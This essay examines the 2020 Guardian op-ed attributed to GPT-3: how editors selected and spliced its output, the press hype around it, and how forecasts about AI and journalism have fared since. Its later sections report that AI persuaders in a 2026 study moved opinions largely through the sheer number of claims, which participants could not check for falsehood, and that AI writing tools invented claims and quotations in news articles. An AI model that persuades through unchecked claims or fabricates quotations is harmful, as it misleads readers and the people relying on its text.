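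Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* contrasts the prediction with the robot's remark that eradicating humanity would be "a rather useless endeavor", and attributes the contradiction to conflicting views in GPT-3's training text. This is plausible, and GPT-3 did sometimes contradict itself within a single text. A simpler explanation is that the two lines may come from different outputs, in which case GPT-3 portrayed the speaker in two different ways and the editors combined them.

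The robot's account of its own life is fiction as well. It complains that editors "killed" its earlier op-eds, and says this was probably because it is an AI. GPT-3 kept no memory from one run to the next, so it couldn't have remembered a rejection even if there had been one. In a passage RMIT quotes, the robot says it taught itself everything it knows by reading the internet, but OpenAI chose the text and ran the training.

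TechTalks objected more broadly that GPT-3 didn't understand what it was saying. It cited tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which GPT-3 wrote that drinking grape juice would kill someone and suggested wearing a bathing suit to court. These examples show that GPT-3 could fail badly at common sense, but they don't show how often it did, just as a list of successes wouldn't show how often it succeeded.

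Whether the op-ed reflected GPT-3's own aims doesn't depend on how much GPT-3 understood. An actor can understand every word of a murderer's speech, but delivering it isn't evidence that the actor plans to kill anyone. To learn anything about GPT-3's own aims, a researcher would at least need to find a pattern that persisted when the prompt gave it a different part to play, and the Guardian's prompt gave it only one part.

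## What the episode showed about hype, and how the forecasts fared

The Guardian's headline was hype because it claimed more than the evidence supported. The paper had evidence that GPT-3 could produce usable paragraphs on a set topic and that editors could build a readable column from them, but the headline credited a robot with the "entire article" and asked whether readers were scared yet.

Several ordinary editorial choices created this gap, and none of them required anyone to lie. The word "robot" suggests a machine that acts by itself, whereas GPT-3 was software that continued a text when somebody ran it. Beckett complained to Tobitt that the subject was "software not some autonomous machine" and that "misleading metaphors" don't help. Asking readers if they were scared presented a demonstration of text generation as a threat, although GPT-3's assignment was to reassure people. The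 editors then picked the best passages and explained this at the foot of the page, where fewer people would see it.

The Guardian had itself covered this problem in 2018, in an article by Oscar Schwartz on how the media gets AI "alarmingly wrong". The Next Web's *A beginners guide to AI* recalled the article in the week of the op-ed. Schwartz discussed headlines claiming that Facebook's researchers had shut down a program because it had invented its own language, when the developers had merely found the results interesting. Genevieve Bell, a professor at the Australian National University, told Schwartz that people have told stories about inanimate things coming to life for thousands of years, and that these stories affect how they interpret the news. The 2020 headline fitted such a story well. TechTalks described "panic posts about AI writing better than humans" on social media, but didn't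 count them.

### The Economist's interview with GPT-2

The closest precedent was an interview with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which The Economist published in November 2019 for its annual issue on the year ahead. Tom Standage, who conducted the interview, introduced the replies as "some of its (unedited) answers", but he had generated five replies to each question and selected "the most coherent, interesting or amusing". Readers could learn this only by following a link at the bottom of the interview to a post on Medium.

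Standage considered "unedited" fair because he had not changed the wording, according to Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?* This overlooks how much selection can improve the results. If GPT-2 gave a sensible reply 30% of the time, at least one of five replies would be sensible about 83% of the time, with no change to the wording. The Guardian's editors changed more than Standage did, since they also cut and spliced the text. But they were more open about it, disclosing the editing on the same page, while The Economist told readers that the replies were unedited.

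Within days of the interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized it in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. Marcus, whose GPT-3 tests TechTalks later cited, argued that the interview made conversational AI seem much closer than it was. Erik Brynjolfsson, a leading AI expert, had called the interview "impressive" on Twitter and its answers "more coherent than those of many humans". He later posted a correction, but the praise got about 75 times as many retweets.

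That figure comes from one pair of tweets, and retweets don't measure how many people read a story. Marcus suspected a similar ratio for other AI stories, but he had only glanced at the numbers. It is still plausible that a surprising claim spreads further than its correction, and the Guardian's follow-up article faced the same difficulty.

Marcus also blamed researchers. A month or so earlier, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had tweeted one judge's praise for a GPT-2 essay entered in an Economist youth contest. He had cherry-picked the reviewer, much as people cherry-pick a model's outputs. Another judge had written that the essay "does not fundamentally answer the question", but people would have discovered this only by following Brockman's link.

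### More careful voices

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower expectations in July 2020. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he tweeted, adding that the model had "serious weaknesses" and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". A Guardian editorial quoted the remark weeks before the op-ed, so the paper had already given its readers a more sober view. Altman still expected much better models. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* included the rest of the tweet, in which he predicted that AI would change the world and called GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse".

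Dale collected eight headlines about GPT-3 from the summer of 2020. The four from technology publications generally balanced admiration with mention of its limitations. The four from general news outlets were more alarming. The New York Times described machines as getting "terrifyingly good" at writing, and the Telegraph said people should be "very worried". But Dale found that the articles were generally less sensational than their titles and usually reported GPT-3's limitations quite well. The sample is small and Dale didn't explain how he chose it, but the articles count against the idea that the press as a whole misreported GPT-3.

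In the articles Dale described, readers who got past an alarming headline usually found a journalist's account of what GPT-3 couldn't do. The op-ed lacked this safeguard because its text was GPT-3's own output, written in the voice of a robot.

The op-ed did start the public debate that Beckett welcomed. Readers discussed the software's "tone, detail and style" in the comments. Some objected that the editing made it hard to judge GPT-3's abilities, so they had evidently read the editor's note.

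### Forecasts about the technology

The complaint about the editing didn't depend on how good GPT-3 was. The Next Web said on the day of publication that none of the critics' qualms concerned the "powerful language model" itself. But some of the coverage also included claims about the technology's current state and future, which need to be checked separately.

TechTalks wrote that GPT-3 "doesn't bring anything new to the table". This was largely right about its design, since GPT-3 was the same general kind of network as GPT-2 with more than 100 times as many parameters. It was wrong about what the larger network could do. TechTalks itself noted that earlier models lost consistency after a few sentences, while GPT-3 often stayed on topic for several paragraphs. Dale cited an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that getting a piece of fiction worth showing took about 100 attempts with GPT-2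 and five with GPT-3. That is one user's impression, but it suggests that cherry-picking was quickly becoming less necessary.

In August 2020 Marcus tweeted that demonstrations of GPT-4 "will still require human cherry picking". Live conversations are a good test of this prediction, because nobody can discard the model's bad replies afterwards.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported four experiments of this kind with 6,923 participants. The AI models included GPT-4o (a later version of GPT-4) and newer systems from several companies. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants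 whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversations did. None of the human groups came close.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
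| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Those who returned for coaching practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

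In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

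The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Marcus's forecast therefore fared badly. AI models, including one from the GPT-4 family, held thousands of conversations without anyone selecting their best replies, and on average they beat skilled people. But unlike an op-ed, a chat partner can answer objections, so Hackenburg and colleagues did not show how a current model's column would compare with a human columnist's.

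Some coverage of Duursma's complaint added a broader forecast, that AI would "remain assistive to humans for the foreseeable future" because it still needed human prompts. In the persuasion experiments, people wrote the instructions and decided which side the AI would argue. If that makes AI assistive, the forecast has held up, but in that sense it rules out very little. Readers who took it to mean that software would not write whole articles were soon wrong. Russell and colleagues found that the detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as AI-generated, not counting those it labelled mixed. By August 2026 about one in four publicly accessible web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

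The same coverage described AI with general human abilities as "likely decades away". The Next Web's guide predicted that it would take "several decades" to build an AI that could both write an op-ed and understand it. The forecast was wrong about writing, but its claim about understanding is hard to judge because the guide didn't explain what an AI would have to do to show that it understood.

General AI is still an open question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters estimated when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, chose 2047. Either date would make "decades away" accurate. But the forecasters answered in the spring, and their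 software estimates may already be too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, yet by late 2026 leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Forecasts about journalism

Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that GPT-3 would not replace human journalists any time soon. She could imagine AI helping with sports or stock market stories, but an ordinary news article "still requires someone to interview people". She also thought human voices would still be wanted on opinion pages.

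Her account of reporting fits one American newsroom well. At Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, reporters collect the facts and an "AI rewrite specialist" uses a version of ChatGPT to turn their notes into articles, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The editor overseeing the project said reporters produced as many stories as before and had gained a day a week for reporting. The paper's top editor said the goal was not to cut jobs.

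By contrast, McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, laid off at least 90 unionised staff in September 2026 while investing in AI, including a tool that mostly summarises articles by McClatchy reporters. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and the Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter. McClatchy told one union that it was not short of money for wages, but that doesn't establish that AI caused the layoffs. Newspapers were cutting jobs long before language models existed.

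Even so, the layoffs expose a weakness in Fontanella-Khan's reassurance that journalists were safe because a machine couldn't do their interviews. An owner can publish fewer interviews. Writing ability also protects journalists less than it did. In *What happened when I asked AI to do my job* (2025), Cuthbertson described repeating a newsletter experiment from November 2022, when the GPT-3 tool had done an acceptable job. Two and a half years later, ChatGPT could imitate his style, which left him worried about his career.

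Fontanella-Khan also misjudged where AI would spread, since the audit by Russell and colleagues found much more AI use in national papers' opinion pieces than in their other articles.

Dale gave advice rather than a prediction. He recommended GPT-3 for writing aids whose users could accept, reject or edit every suggestion, and considered question-answering "a risk too far" because nothing ensured that the model's text was true. The Cleveland desk follows this advice fairly closely. Its AI invents material, especially quotations, but staff check each article and say no such error has reached print.

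Human control helps only if somebody checks the text. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled as AI-generated. Tobitt (2026) recorded in *AI in journalism* that The New York Times had printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Dale had foreseen this danger and warned that people could learn to rely too much on writing aids.

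His warning about question-answering was sensible for GPT-3, but it doesn't apply as straightforwardly to later models. In the persuasion experiments, some AI models were more consistently accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far worse.

### The headline six years later

A current model can write a complete op-ed without an editor, but the 2020 headline is still inaccurate because it described a particular article, which the Guardian's editors had put together.

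The Guardian's editing made the op-ed poor evidence of what GPT-3 could do, but it wasn't evidence of a limit on GPT-3, let alone on its successors. Forecasting progress required comparing unselected outputs from successive models, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was already large.

An example in Marcus's 2019 essay shows that the two questions can have different answers. In 2015 the Guardian interviewed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and paraphrased him as suggesting that Google was "on the brink" of algorithms capable of natural conversation. Marcus listed this as hype and pointed out that, four years later, machines were still a long way from conversing naturally without human help. He also warned that such overpromising might bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. He was right that Hinton had promised too much too soon, but the AI winter has not come, and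 OpenAI released ChatGPT three years after the essay.
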